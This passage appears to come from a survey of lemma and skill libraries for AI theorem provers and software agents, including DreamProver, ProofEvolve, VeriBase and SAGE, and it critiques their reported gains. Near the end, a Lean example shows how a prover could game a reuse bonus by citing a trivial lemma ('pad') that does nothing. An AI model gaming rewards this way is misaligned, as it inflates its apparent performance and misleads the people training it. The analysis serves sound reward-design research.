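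It then adds 20 of them to its library and can put any of the 20 on the pile in a single action, as if it were an axiom. With 23 formulas to choose from instead of 3, the number of possible proofs rises from 471 to about 1.4 million. The proofs can also stand in for much longer ones. Four lemmas that each took seven actions, combined with three uses of modus ponens, make a proof that would take 31 actions from the axioms. By the sixth generation, the theoretical limit is 8,191 actions.

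### Dropping special cases and scoring reprovability

Ota and colleagues select lemmas in two steps. The first, a generality filter, drops any theorem that is a special case of another candidate. For example, replacing A with A → B turns A → A into (A → B) → (A → B), so the filter keeps A → A and drops the longer theorem.

The second step ranks the remaining theorems by how reliably the policy can prove them again. If the system has tried to prove a theorem n times and succeeded m times, its reprovability is

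(m + 1) / (n + 2)

The theorems with the lowest scores go into the library because the system has found their proofs once but may not find them again. Storing such a theorem turns a difficult stretch of proof into one action.

The formula is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A theorem that failed in both of its attempts scores 1/4. One that failed in all 50 attempts scores 1/52, or about 0.02, and goes ahead of the first. The plain success rate would be 0 for both, although two failures could easily be bad luck. A theorem with no attempts scores 1/2.

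Each generation has 204,800 attempts, and the system picks the goals at random from the theorems it has found. If it has found 20,000, each gets about ten attempts. A theorem scores 1/12, or about 0.08, if all ten fail, and many theorems could tie at that score. Theorems found early in the generation get more attempts and so have a better chance of reaching a very low score, which means a lemma's rank depends partly on its age, as it does with reuse counts.

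The library grew by 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 theorems over six generations, for a total of 38. After each addition, Ota and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch, because the set of possible actions had changed.

### Results on textbook problems

The system discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including nine (30%) of the 30 problems that Ota and colleagues took from Kleene's textbook. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, the strongest language model they tested, proved seven of the 30 (about 23%) without lemmas.

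A difference of two problems is too small to rank the two systems, which also did different tasks. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the other system got credit for anything it found during its entire run. Ota and colleagues say they are not claiming to outperform language models in general. They use the comparison to show that the problems are hard to prove in this Hilbert system.

In the more important experiment, Ota and colleagues gave the 38 theorems to language models as lemmas. Success rates rose for GPT-4o and the GPT-5 variants. This is better evidence of usefulness than a judge's opinion, because the lemmas helped other systems prove textbook theorems that had played no part in building the library. But Ota and colleagues did not try 38 theorems chosen another way, such as by reuse count or at random, so the result does not show that low reprovability was a good way to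 choose the library. They also tested only one logic, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

They give three examples of theorems that GPT-5 proved only when it had the lemmas. The proofs cite five of the 38:

| Lemma, from Ota and colleagues | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Thm1 | ¬A → (A → B) | A contradiction implies anything |
| Thm2 | (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))) | The second axiom with an extra assumption, D |
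| Thm3 | (A → B) → ((C → A) → (C → B)) | Two implications form a chain |
| Thm4 | (¬A → ¬(B → (C → B))) → A | If "not A" would make the first axiom false, then A is true |
| Thm5 | ((A → (B → C)) → (((A → B) → (A → C)) → D)) → ((A → (B → C)) → D) | A proof can omit an assumption that the second axiom already supplies |

Thm1 and Thm3 are standard facts of logic, and each nearly restates one of the three theorems that GPT-5 proved with their help. The theorem A → (¬A → B) is Thm1 with its two assumptions in the opposite order, and (A → B) → ((B → C) → (A → C)) is Thm3 with the same change and different letters. However, reversing two assumptions takes several steps in a Hilbert system.

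Thm2 looks pointless, since D has nothing to do with the rest of the formula. But it helps to reverse the assumptions in the first example. Applying Thm2 to Thm1 gives

D → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B))

The second axiom turns this into

(D → (¬A → A)) → (D → (¬A → B))

If we set D to A, the part before the main arrow becomes A → (¬A → A), which is an instance of the first axiom. Modus ponens then gives A → (¬A → B), the theorem we wanted. The apparently useless D is now one of the theorem's assumptions. A person or a language model might well have discarded Thm2 based on its appearance.

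Thm4 and Thm5 are odder, because each contains a whole axiom. A logician would probably prefer ¬¬A → A to Thm4, but the generality filter can't make that replacement because it only compares theorems by substitution. Thm4 can't be obtained from ¬¬A → A by substitution, and replacing B → (C → B) in Thm4 with a single letter would make it false. GPT-5 still used Thm4 in one of the three proofs and Thm5 in another. These proofs are examples of success, so they are weak evidence about the 33 lemmas they did not use.

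All five lemmas have seven-action proofs from the axioms, so citing one instead of proving it again can save six actions. Seven actions is also the limit for each attempt, so a ranking by difficulty would probably pick theorems with proofs near that length, whether or not they were useful in other proofs.

### Comparing reuse with reprovability

Reuse and reprovability can give opposite rankings. A trivial lemma that 200 proofs cite and that the policy proves again in 48 of 50 attempts would have a high reuse count, but Ota and colleagues' method would leave it out because its reprovability is 49/52, or 0.94. A convoluted theorem that no later proof cites and that the policy never proves again in 50 attempts would have a reuse count of 0, but its reprovability of 0.02 would put it near the top of their list.

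The generality filter removes some convoluted theorems, but only when the system has also found a more general version. Minimo's group-theory conjecture, for instance, is a special case of a statement with x in place of (g⁻¹)². If the system had found that statement, the filter could drop the conjecture, but it would keep the more general statement, which is just as pointless.

Reprovability resembles Kaliszyk and Urban's measure of effort. Their provers did worse with lemmas chosen by that measure unless it was combined with a measure of use. The Hilbert system may have avoided this problem because its library had only 38 lemmas, and a model can ignore bad lemmas more easily among 38 than among 10,000.

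Reprovability has a practical advantage, because the system can score a theorem in the same generation it is found, without waiting for later proofs. A prover could therefore admit lemmas that are hard to reprove and later drop those that no other proof has used. Ota and colleagues' system never removes a lemma. UseFor's likelihood criterion might combine difficulty and reuse more directly, because a lemma scores well only if it applies to other proofs and replaces steps that the model finds difficult.

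No one has compared these methods directly, although it would be fairly simple to do. UseFor and the system by Ota and colleagues both work in propositional logic, and Minimo's collection of Kleene's theorems is available as a test. Researchers could choose 38 lemmas by reuse, 38 by reprovability and 38 at random from the same discoveries, then measure the marginal gain from each group with the same prover.

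## DreamProver and ProofEvolve: libraries whose reuse was measured

*DreamProver*, from April 2026, drops the lemmas that its proofs use least, whereas the Hilbert-system learner never removes any. *DreamProver* also counts how often the remaining lemmas appear in proofs of held-out theorems, which LEGO-Prover's original evaluation did not do.

### How DreamProver builds and prunes its library

DreamProver works on one area of mathematics at a time. It starts with an empty library and runs five cycles over about 100 training theorems. Each cycle has a wake stage and a sleep stage, as in DreamCoder. A general language model such as GPT-5.3-Codex does all the writing, and its weights never change.

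In the wake stage, the model receives a training theorem and the whole library. It makes up to four attempts at a proof, correcting each one when Lean reports errors. If an attempt succeeds, DreamProver saves the theorem for later use in creating new lemmas. If they all fail, the model writes a sketch, which is a proof that leaves its intermediate claims unproved. Each of these claims becomes a separate theorem. DreamProver checks that these theorems would complete the original proof, then tries to prove them in the same way, splitting them again if necessary.

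In the sleep stage, the model writes a short description of each saved theorem, and a clustering algorithm groups theorems with similar descriptions. For each group, the model proposes general lemmas that could help prove the theorems in it. DreamProver keeps a proposal only if its logical structure resembles that of at least one theorem in the group. This filter removes irrelevant proposals, but a lemma that nearly repeats one of the theorems passes easily.

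DreamProver then updates the library in three steps:

1. If the library is full, it removes the lemmas that proofs in past wake stages used least.
2. It discards any proposal that is too similar to a lemma already in the library.
3. It asks the model to prove the remaining proposals, and Lean checks the proofs.

The second step uses tree edit distance. A formula can be written as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or numbers at the tips. The distance between two formulas measures how much must change to turn one tree into the other. For example, turning x² ≥ 0 into x⁴ ≥ 0 takes one change. Some duplicates can still get through, because two versions of the same fact, such as a² + b² ≥ 2ab and (a − b)² ≥ 0, can have very different trees.

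Usage matters in the first step. *DreamProver* calls its rule "least-recently-used" but describes it as removing the lemmas with the lowest frequency of use. A lemma used ten times in the first cycle and never since would survive a frequency rule but not a recency rule. Counting all past uses favours old lemmas, much as connection counts did in FERMAT. New lemmas get some protection because DreamProver adds them after the removal step, so they go through at least one wake stage before it can drop them.

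Usage therefore decides which lemmas stay in the library, but it doesn't train the model, because the score S in the earlier formula r + λS isn't part of any reward. When later proofs use a lemma the model invented, the only effect on the model is that the lemma stays in its prompt.

It is also unclear how much the eviction rule limited library size. The paper says the rule kept the library below 100 lemmas but does not give the limit. The final libraries for inequalities, number theory and combinatorics had 41, 75 and 39 lemmas. If the limit was close to 100, DreamProver may have evicted few or no lemmas in these areas.

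### Results and ablations

The table shows how many test theorems GPT-5.3-Codex proved with three methods. In the first, it made 32 attempts at a complete proof. The second is Hilbert, a 2025 system that repeatedly splits a theorem into smaller ones and calls on a specialised prover, but keeps no library between problems.

| Area, from *DreamProver* | Test theorems | Model alone | Hilbert | DreamProver |
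|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 154 | 56 | 89 | 104 |
| Number theory | 106 | 15 | 16 | 37 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 12 | 17 | 26 |
| Plane geometry | 69 | 36 | Not tested | 51 |
| Machine learning theory | 122 | 59 | Not tested | 95 |

DreamProver also used 48% fewer output tokens than Hilbert on the test theorems, but that figure excludes the tokens used to build the library. When the tokens for about 100 training theorems per area are included, the two systems are roughly equal on inequalities and number theory. On combinatorics, DreamProver uses over 40% more tokens than Hilbert, because the training tokens are spread over only 43 test theorems. None of these totals includes input tokens, although DreamProver puts the whole library in every prompt. Still, DreamProver solved 104 inequalities to Hilbert's 89 and 37 number theory problems to Hilbert's 16, which is a good result for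 about the same output.

Hilbert has no library and also differs from DreamProver in other ways, so the ablations are better evidence of what the library contributed. They cover three collections of competition inequalities.

| Version, from *DreamProver* | 567NEQ (92) | ChenNEQ (42) | MO-INT (20) | Total (154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55 | 33 | 16 | 104 |
| Without iterative refinement | 31 | 30 | 15 | 76 |
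| Without refinement or clustering | 21 | 23 | 9 | 53 |
| No library | 23 | 24 | 8 | 55 |
| Single pass with retrieval, similar to LEGO-Prover | 27 | 25 | 9 | 61 |

The full library raised the number of theorems solved from 55 to 104, a marginal gain of 49 if we ignore the work of building it. But the version with no library is a weak baseline. It did no better than the model alone, while Hilbert solved 89 without any learned lemmas. A stronger search could probably have solved some of the 49 extra theorems without the library.

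Without iterative refinement, DreamProver makes its lemmas in a single pass, and the total falls by 28 theorems to 76. The 567NEQ collection accounts for 24 of those losses, so the other two collections provide little evidence that repeated cycles help. Without clustering as well, DreamProver derives lemmas from each theorem separately, and the library becomes so large that the model has trouble finding the useful ones. The total then drops to 53, two fewer than with no library. That difference could easily be chance, but the extra lemmas clearly didn't help. Kaliszyk and Urban had seen a larger drop when their provers could draw on every Flyspeck lemma.

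None of these versions isolates the effect of dropping little-used lemmas. Removing refinement removes the repeated rounds of abstraction as well as any pruning. A direct test would keep the library at a fixed size and compare dropping the least-used lemmas with dropping lemmas at random.

### Transfer and repeated reuse

*DreamProver* also counts how often proofs of the test theorems used its lemmas. The averages in the fifth column are the total uses divided by the number of lemmas used.

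| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Uses per used lemma | Theorems proved | Proofs using a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 2.7 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 1.3 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 1.2 | 26 | 18 |

In all, the test proofs used 83 of the 155 lemmas, and 118 of the 167 proofs used at least one. The paper calls a lemma reused even if only one test proof used it. These counts establish transfer, meaning that lemmas made from one set of theorems helped to prove others. The result is much better than what the audit of LEGO-Prover found, but it doesn't show how many lemmas were used for several test theorems.

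The paper does not list the uses of each lemma, but its totals limit how many could have been reused. In number theory, 29 lemmas were used 37 times in total. Counting one use for each lemma leaves eight, so at most eight lemmas were used more than once. By the same calculation, at most four of the 19 combinatorics lemmas were reused. Inequalities have 58 uses left over, enough for all 35 lemmas to have been reused, though a few popular lemmas could also account for most of them.

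Some of the uses may also come from the same proof. One of the published proofs shows that, for positive a, b and c,

a/√(a² + 8bc) + b/√(b² + 8ac) + c/√(c² + 8ab) ≥ 1

It relies on a general inequality known as Titu's lemma:

x²/a + y²/b + z²/c ≥ (x + y + z)²/(a + b + c)

The first application shows that the sum is at least (a + b + c)²/D, where D is a times the first square root plus b times the second plus c times the third. The second application helps to show that D is at most (a + b + c)², so the sum is at least 1. A library should contain lemmas like this one. But if the table counts citations, this proof adds two to the count, even though applying a lemma twice in one proof isn't reuse.

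Lemmas used only once are common in human-written libraries too. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared Mathlib with several other Lean libraries and found that declarations with exactly one use make up 31% of Mathlib's text and 37–61% of the text in four AI-generated libraries. In DreamProver's number theory library, at least 21 of the 75 lemmas (28%) had exactly one use. The Mathlib and DreamProver figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of text and the other a share of lemmas, and Mathlib has far more proofs in which a second use could occur. Even so, low average reuse over about a hundred test theorems does not show that the lemmas are poor, though it means that a reward for repeated reuse would have had few lemmas to apply to outside inequalities.

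A proof can also use a lemma it didn't need. On inequalities, 33 of the full system's 104 proofs used no library lemma, and the version without a library solved 55 theorems. If the full system also solved those 55, then at least 22 of the 71 proofs that cite a lemma were for theorems the model could prove without one.

Many of the lemmas are also textbook facts. The published examples include Fermat's little theorem, the infinitude of the primes and Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients. Mathlib already contains all of these in some form, so a proof could have cited Mathlib's version. The library may therefore help largely by showing the model the right 40 or 75 facts, which would be valuable but different from discovering new abstractions. A control that gave the model an equally short list of Mathlib theorems would help to separate the two effects.

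### ProofEvolve and the grow-or-reset experiment

ProofEvolve, from August 2026, also keeps its language model fixed. It represents a proof attempt as a graph of goals, in which each step reduces one goal to simpler ones. When the kernel accepts a proof of an intermediate goal, ProofEvolve stores the result in a library, even if the main theorem is still unproved.

Before storing a result, it removes whatever the proof did not need. Suppose that a theorem concerns a prime p and a real number x between 0 and 1, and that the model proves x² ≤ x along the way. ProofEvolve would store

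for every real x, if 0 ≤ x and x ≤ 1, then x² ≤ x

and leave out the prime. If a later goal is y² ≤ y, the model can apply the stored result. Lean checks that the conclusion matches, and any condition that it can't prove immediately, such as 0 ≤ y, becomes a new goal.

This procedure replaces the theorem's local variables with general ones but leaves fixed numbers alone, so LEGO-Prover's lemma about powers of 2 and 3 would keep those numbers. ProofEvolve never removes anything from the library. It finds stored results by similarity of meaning, without considering how often other proofs have used them.

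*ProofEvolve* reports that its full system solved an average of 32 out of 60 olympiad-level problems, and 14 when it could not apply stored results. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from sharing results between problems, because the library also stores results from the current problem. An abandoned attempt can therefore supply lemmas for the next attempt at the same theorem.

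The grow-or-reset experiment, on families of related synthetic theorems, separates the two sources by changing only whether the library carries over from one theorem to the next. Carrying it over raised the share of theorems solved from 7.3% to 19.8%.

This is the same kind of test as turning off sharing in LEGO-Prover, which made no difference there. The different results may be due as much to the theorems as to the systems. ProofEvolve's researchers had deliberately put lemmas worth sharing into each family. The experiment therefore shows that the system can find and apply a relevant lemma when one exists, but not how often one would exist for ordinary problems.

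### Old proofs as examples

A second experiment used competition-style theorems from Lean Workbook, a large public collection. The researchers removed duplicates and divided the rest into 9,968 source theorems and 1,000 held-out ones. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, attempted each source theorem once, and its 5,546 accepted proofs became the library.

Held-out theorems that nearly copied library entries could still have made the library look useful. Five Claude models compared each held-out theorem with its 64 closest matches in the library, and the researchers dropped every theorem that at least two models flagged as a near-copy. This left 744 theorems, of which 120 had one flag.

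Qwen then had one attempt at each theorem, with some of the library's proofs in its prompt as examples. Lean did not load these proofs, so the model could not cite them as lemmas.

| Examples in the prompt, from *ProofEvolve* | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.5% |
| 8 chosen at random | 49.6% |
| 8 most similar, from 1,000 proofs | 52.8% |
| 8 most similar, from all 5,546 proofs | 53.4% |
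| 64 most similar, from all 5,546 proofs | 54.8% |

Random examples made almost no difference, so the 3.9-point gain from eight similar proofs came from their relevance. Over three runs, the model succeeded with eight similar proofs in 351 cases where it had failed without examples. In 322 of these (91.7%), the new proof did not match any example word for word. However, the comparison ignored only comments and spacing, so a copied proof with one renamed variable would count as new.

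The 351 cases also overstate the library's effect. A gain of 3.9 points on 744 theorems is about 29 theorems per run, or 87 over three runs, so there must have been about 264 cases in which the model succeeded without examples and failed with them. Much of the 351 is probably chance variation between attempts. If all 29 word-for-word matches depended on the library, copying could explain up to a third of the net gain.

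These figures also suggest that a second attempt would have helped more than the library did. Attempting each theorem without examples as well as with them would solve those 264 extra cases, or about 12% of the total. Building the library took roughly 13 attempts for every theorem in the final test. But one library can be reused for any number of later theorems, while a second attempt has to be made for each one.

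One of the published proofs illustrates what the model took from its examples. The target was to show that, for x between 0 and 1,

|x(x − 1)(x⁶ + 2x⁴ + 3x² + 4)| < 5/2

One example in the prompt proved that x − x² is at most 1/4, using the hint that (x − 1/2)² can't be negative. The model's proof gave the same hint to Lean's automation but used a different argument overall. A reuse count would not include the example, because the accepted proof never cites it. Wang and colleagues made a similar argument for LEGO-Prover, and here the comparison with random examples supports it, though one of the three runs with random examples also proved this theorem.

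### VeriBase: libraries for software verification

Programs share more structure than competition problems do. Many sort lists, search strings or add up numbers, so proofs about them repeatedly use the same facts. VeriBase, from November 2026, builds libraries for tasks in which a model must write a program and prove that it meets a specification.

VeriBase first solved 3,835 of 4,191 programming tasks. A language model then split the solutions into smaller functions and theorems and generalized them. For example, one program sorted numbers by their last digit. The model generalized that program's function for inserting a number into a list, and the theorems about it, to support sorting by any property.

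VeriBase next counts recurrence, keeping a candidate only if at least three tasks contain something with a similar description. This score measures how often separate solutions needed something similar before the library offered it, so unlike a reuse count, it's available immediately and gives old entries no advantage. It could favour trivial facts, since those recur most, but the model skips candidates it considers trivial or already covered and merges those that overlap. The final library has 1,609 definitions and 3,239 theorems, and more than half of these entries concern lists.

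*VeriBase* reports tests with three language models on three benchmarks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The average success rate was 63.0% without a library and 73.0% with the general one. Adding a second library, built from other tasks in the same benchmark, raised it to 78.5%. The general library cost about $431 to build, while running all the tests without a library cost roughly $600, so a baseline with the same total budget could have spent much more time on each task.

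An ablation on 100 competitive programming tasks shows how much depended on curation.

| Library, from *VeriBase* | Definitions and theorems | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69 |
| Original solutions, without processing | 37,603 | 72 |
| Without generalisation | 9,964 | 71 |
| Without merging and final selection | 17,145 | 65 |
| Theorems only, none about library code | 1,399 | 74 |
| Definitions only | 2,042 | 75 |
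| Full library | 5,940 | 85 |

Again, a large, poorly organised library did slightly worse than no library. The version without merging had passed the recurrence filter, so recurrence alone was not enough to produce a useful library.

With both libraries available, the three models completed 661 tasks in total, compared with 531 without a library. Of the 661 solutions, 173 explicitly name a library theorem and 117 name library code. Both counts are lower bounds because they miss short names and uses inside automated tactics. Like DreamProver's table, these results establish transfer but don't show how many separate tasks used each theorem.

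One case does show lemmas being reused on a quite different problem. VeriBase derived a function for the largest number in a list, and two theorems about it, from a task about seats in a waiting room. A later solution to a task about removing one interval from a set used all three. GLM 5.2, one of the three models, ran out of time on that later task without a library and finished it in 213 seconds with one.

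### Tasks that share lemmas by design

How much a library helped in these experiments seems to depend heavily on how the test tasks relate to the tasks used to build the library. The table shows the main comparisons, along with the LEGO-Prover test with sharing turned off.

| Experiment | Relation between library and test tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProofEvolve*, synthetic theorems | Later theorems depend on lemmas from earlier ones | 7.3% | 19.8% |
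| *VeriBase*, software repositories | Tasks from the same projects, with human lemmas removed | 56.3% | 77.0% |
| *DreamProver*, inequalities | Same topic, different collections | 35.7% | 67.5% |
| *VeriBase*, general library | Similar programming tasks, mostly from other sources | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| *ProofEvolve*, Lean Workbook | Same collection, with near-duplicates removed | 49.5% | 53.4% |
| LEGO-Prover with Llama | Mixed competition problems, with sharing off or on | 30.9% | 29.0% |

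The systems and budgets differ, so the exact order of the gains means little. But the largest gains come from tasks with an obvious common core, and the smallest come from mixed problems or a collection with its near-duplicates removed.

The repository test is especially favourable to a library. It uses existing software projects that people had already organised around shared lemmas, so there was a good library to rediscover. The supporting theorems that people had written were removed, and VeriBase constructed replacements from some of the projects' proofs. With GLM 5.2, the replacements raised success from 62% to 81%, close to the 84% that the model reached with the original theorems.

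In DreamProver's test on machine learning theory, the training and test theorems similarly came from the same benchmark, which draws on two existing Lean libraries. One published proof, about gradient descent, first shows that the gradient at the minimum is zero and then cites a library lemma that is almost the same as the target theorem. This counts as transfer to a held-out theorem, although the lemma supplies nearly all of the argument and may apply to few other problems.

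VeriBase's general library raised the average by 10 points, and its benchmark-specific libraries added 5.5 more, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't require training tasks from the same benchmark. However, the general library still came largely from the same kind of short programming exercise as the benchmarks. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers excluded overlap by checking problem identifiers, which would miss the same exercise under another name.

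Hardware verification problems also share structure. In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a prover on 63 circuit designs, many for arithmetic. The prover's library includes a theorem about how carries pass from block to block in one kind of adder, which can apply to other circuits with the same pattern. The accumulated library made proofs 16.3% shorter and cut verification time by 23.2%.

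Choosing related tasks is reasonable if a prover will face such tasks. A company that verifies hundreds of similar circuits should want a library that exploits their similarity. But the reuse count then depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the lemmas. A theorem about carries might be used thirty times in proofs about adders but never in proofs about sorting programs. Researchers could measure this dependence by testing a fixed library on a series of task sets, from ones much like the training tasks to unrelated ones.

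## SAGE: a reinforcement-learning bonus for reusing skills

Neither DreamProver nor ProofEvolve trains its language model. SAGE does, and its training reward includes a bonus for reuse. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind LEGO-Prover, describe it in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*. Rather than proving theorems, SAGE's agent, a language model that acts through software, learns to do everyday digital tasks such as sending messages and transferring money.

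### Skills and sequential rollout

A skill in SAGE is a Python function that the agent writes. For example, `spotify_login` looks up the user's password and then logs in to the music service. The agent defines a function, calls it immediately and corrects it if it fails. Any function that runs without an error goes into the library, and for later tasks the system retrieves functions and adds them to the agent's prompt. Running without an error is a weaker test than a kernel's proof check, because code can run and still do the wrong thing.

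The tasks come from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine apps. Its 750 tasks form 250 scenarios, each with three tasks that have similar instructions. In one scenario, one task is to text any of the user's parents and siblings who have no account with the payment service Venmo, and the next is to do the same for siblings and roommates. After training, the agent wrote five functions for the first of these and completed the second by calling each function once.

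In ordinary reinforcement learning, each task is a separate episode, so a skill saved during one task cannot be reused in a later one. SAGE instead uses sequential rollout, in which the agent attempts two tasks from the same scenario in order. The skill library starts empty, and whatever the agent saves during the first task is available during the second. SAGE runs each pair eight times, with a separate library for each run.

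### The skill-integrated reward

Let r₁ and r₂ be the ordinary rewards for the two tasks. Each is a completion rate between 0 and 1, which AppWorld computes by checking the final state of the apps. Let s₁ be 1 if r₁ = 1 and 0 otherwise, and define s₂ in the same way. Let u be 1 if the second attempt uses a skill that the first one generated, and 0 if it doesn't. The skill-integrated rewards are

R₁ = r₁ + s₁ × s₂ × u

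R₂ = r₂ + s₂ × u

Each bonus is worth 1, as much as completing a task. The agent also receives a penalty of 1 if it ends a task with a response that contains no code.

| First task | Second task | Uses a skill from the first | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Complete | Complete | No | 1 | 1 |
| Complete | 60% complete | Yes | 1 | 0.6 |
| 60% complete | Complete | Yes | 0.6 | 2 |

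In the last row, the agent earns a bonus for using the skill but not for writing it, because it failed the task it wrote the skill for.

SAGE compares each R₁ with the average R₁ of the eight attempts at the first task, and credits the difference to every token the agent wrote during that attempt. It does the same with R₂ for the second task, so inventing and citing are credited separately. The credit is coarse, so if the agent writes five functions and later uses only one, the tokens of all five receive the same credit.

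For longer chains of tasks, the bonus for writing skills stays at 1 however many later tasks use them, so it doesn't measure how often a skill is reused. A task in the middle of the chain can earn another 1 for using earlier skills. Training on chains of three tasks gave worse results than training on pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent writes most of the useful skills during the first task, and that later attempts start from such different libraries that comparing them adds noise.

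### Results on AppWorld

The table shows results on the 168 normal test tasks, which form 56 scenarios of three tasks each. A scenario counts as complete only if the agent completes all three. The underlying model is Qwen2.5-32B. The reinforcement learning without skills uses GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also uses GRPO.

| Version, from Wang and colleagues | Tasks | Scenarios | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
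|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to use skills, no training | 30.7% | 19.6% | 13.4 | 2,988 |
| Trained to imitate Claude's use of skills | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| GRPO without skills | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Imitation, then GRPO without skills | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE (imitation, then the reuse bonus) | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| SAGE tested with no skills available | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |

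The 59% token saving over GRPO that the paper highlights seems to come from imitating Claude rather than from reusing skills, because GRPO used even fewer tokens than SAGE when it started from the same imitation training. The gain in completed scenarios is more convincing, because SAGE leads both versions of GRPO by about nine points. On a harder set of 417 tasks, some of which need apps that never appeared in training, SAGE completed 50.1% and GRPO 40.7%.

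The last two rows come closest to showing the marginal gain from skills. With its skills, the trained agent completed 0.6 percentage points more tasks (about one more out of 168) and 5.9 points more scenarios (about three more out of 56). The scenario gain can be larger if skills concentrate successes in the same scenarios, since a function that works for one task in a scenario will probably work for the other two. Skills also cut steps and tokens by about a quarter, so the library mostly saved work on tasks that the agent could already do.

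The bonus also depended on the imitation stage. When Wang and colleagues skipped that stage, SAGE completed only 40.7% of the tasks. The untrained model rarely used skills well, so it had few chances to earn the bonus. LEGO-Prover would likewise have had few chances to earn a reward for reuse.

### More reuse, but not clearly better skills

To isolate the bonus's effect, Wang and colleagues trained two other versions with sequential rollout. One used only the ordinary rewards, r₁ and r₂, and completed 69.8% of tasks and 55.4% of scenarios, compared with 72.0% and 60.7% for the full reward. The other added 1 to each task's reward whenever both tasks succeeded, whether or not the agent used a skill. It completed 67.9% of tasks and 56.6% of scenarios.

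The bonus for reuse did best, but it beat the ordinary reward by only about four tasks or three scenarios. The figures are averages over three test runs of one trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

With the bonus, the agent wrote more skills, used more of them and used them more often than with either alternative reward. But when it used a skill, it succeeded at about the same rate under all three rewards. Wang and colleagues did not measure how complex or general the skills were, so there is no direct evidence that the bonus improved them.

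The retrieval tests suggest that many skills were narrow. By default, the agent sees only skills from the same scenario, which requires a scenario label that real tasks would not have. Retrieving skills from tasks with similar wording worked almost as well, but tasks in the same AppWorld scenario share their wording, sometimes exactly. When the system searched the whole library for functions relevant to the task, the agent completed 66.3% of tasks, five percentage points fewer than with no skills. Poor retrieval may explain part of that drop, and Wang and colleagues also found it hard to adapt skills across scenarios.

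### The same rule in a theorem prover

Suppose a prover attempts two related theorems in order, such as `three_in_a_row` and `sum_of_products` from the earlier Lean example. The kernel supplies r₁ and r₂, which are now 0 or 1. If the prover states `consecutive_even` during its first proof and cites it in the second, each attempt earns 2, compared with 1 if it proves both theorems without sharing a lemma.

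Several features of the rule would block empty reuse:

- A citation in a failed proof earns nothing, because the bonus requires r₂ = 1.
- The prover can't earn the inventor's bonus by producing lemmas and neglecting its target, because that bonus also requires r₁ = 1.
- A lemma that only its own theorem uses earns no bonus.
- Citing a lemma fifty times pays no more than citing it once.

None of these conditions depends on whether the lemma helped. Here the prover states a trivial lemma while proving the first theorem and cites it in passing in the second:

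```lean
lemma pad (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl

theorem sum_of_products (m n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ m * (m + 1) + n * (n + 1) := by
  have unused := pad m
  exact dvd_add (Nat.even_mul_succ_self m).two_dvd
    (Nat.even_mul_succ_self n).two_dvd
```

The last two lines prove the theorem from a fact already in Mathlib, and the line with `pad` does nothing. Both attempts still earn 2. Deleting unused steps before counting would catch this case, but the prover could instead use `pad` in a needless rewriting step that the rest of the proof depends on. TroVE's one-line functions could have earned such a bonus thousands of times. The saving formula would give `pad` a score of −1.

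The pressure to cite something would be greatest on easy theorems. If all eight second attempts succeed, the prover learns nothing from the ordinary reward, because every attempt scores the same as the average. With the bonus, if six of the eight cite an earlier lemma, those six earn 2, the other two earn 1, and the average is 1.75. Training then makes the six more likely and the two direct proofs less likely, because the direct proofs score 0.75 below the average, even if they are shorter.

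SAGE guards against trivial skills mainly through its prompt, which requires each function to involve several steps, take parameters instead of fixed values and differ from existing skills. The reward doesn't enforce any of this. The prompt also forbids functions that call other skills. In a prover, that rule would stop lemmas from earning credit by citing one another, but it would also lose the large savings that come from building lemmas on lemmas.

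### Paying for use or for the difference it makes

*ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar bonus on competition mathematics with numerical or symbolic answers. Its skills are short notes on method, such as advice to rewrite both sides of an equation as powers of the same base. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct one earns 1, and a correct one that uses a selected skill earns 2. Without the bonus, skill use fell from 73% to 31%, and accuracy on a large set of olympiad problems fell from 28.0% to 25.7%.

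This is some evidence that a bonus for using skills can help with mathematics. But Li and colleagues also show that a correct solution without a skill scores below average whenever a group has more skill-assisted successes than failures, so training discourages it, as in the example of the eight proofs. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on whole episodes does not reliably teach a model when to use a skill.

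A bonus could instead depend on how much a skill changes the result. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Skill Generation and Policy Optimization*, split the attempts at each task into two halves. The first half uses the skills already retrieved for the task. The model writes a new skill based on those attempts, and the second half has that skill as well. The skill's score is

average reward with the skill − average reward without it

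This is a marginal gain measured during training. It needs no extra attempts because the model trains on both halves. Under this rule, `pad` would score about zero no matter how often proofs cited it. The score resembles UseFor's test of whether a lemma makes proofs more likely.

Zhang and colleagues first applied the test to skills written by GPT-5.4 and found that the skills' average effect stayed close to zero throughout training. A few helped, but many did nothing or made results worse. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) suggests that even a relevant skill can fail to help because the agent may already be able to do the task, and the extra instructions take up context and sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one.

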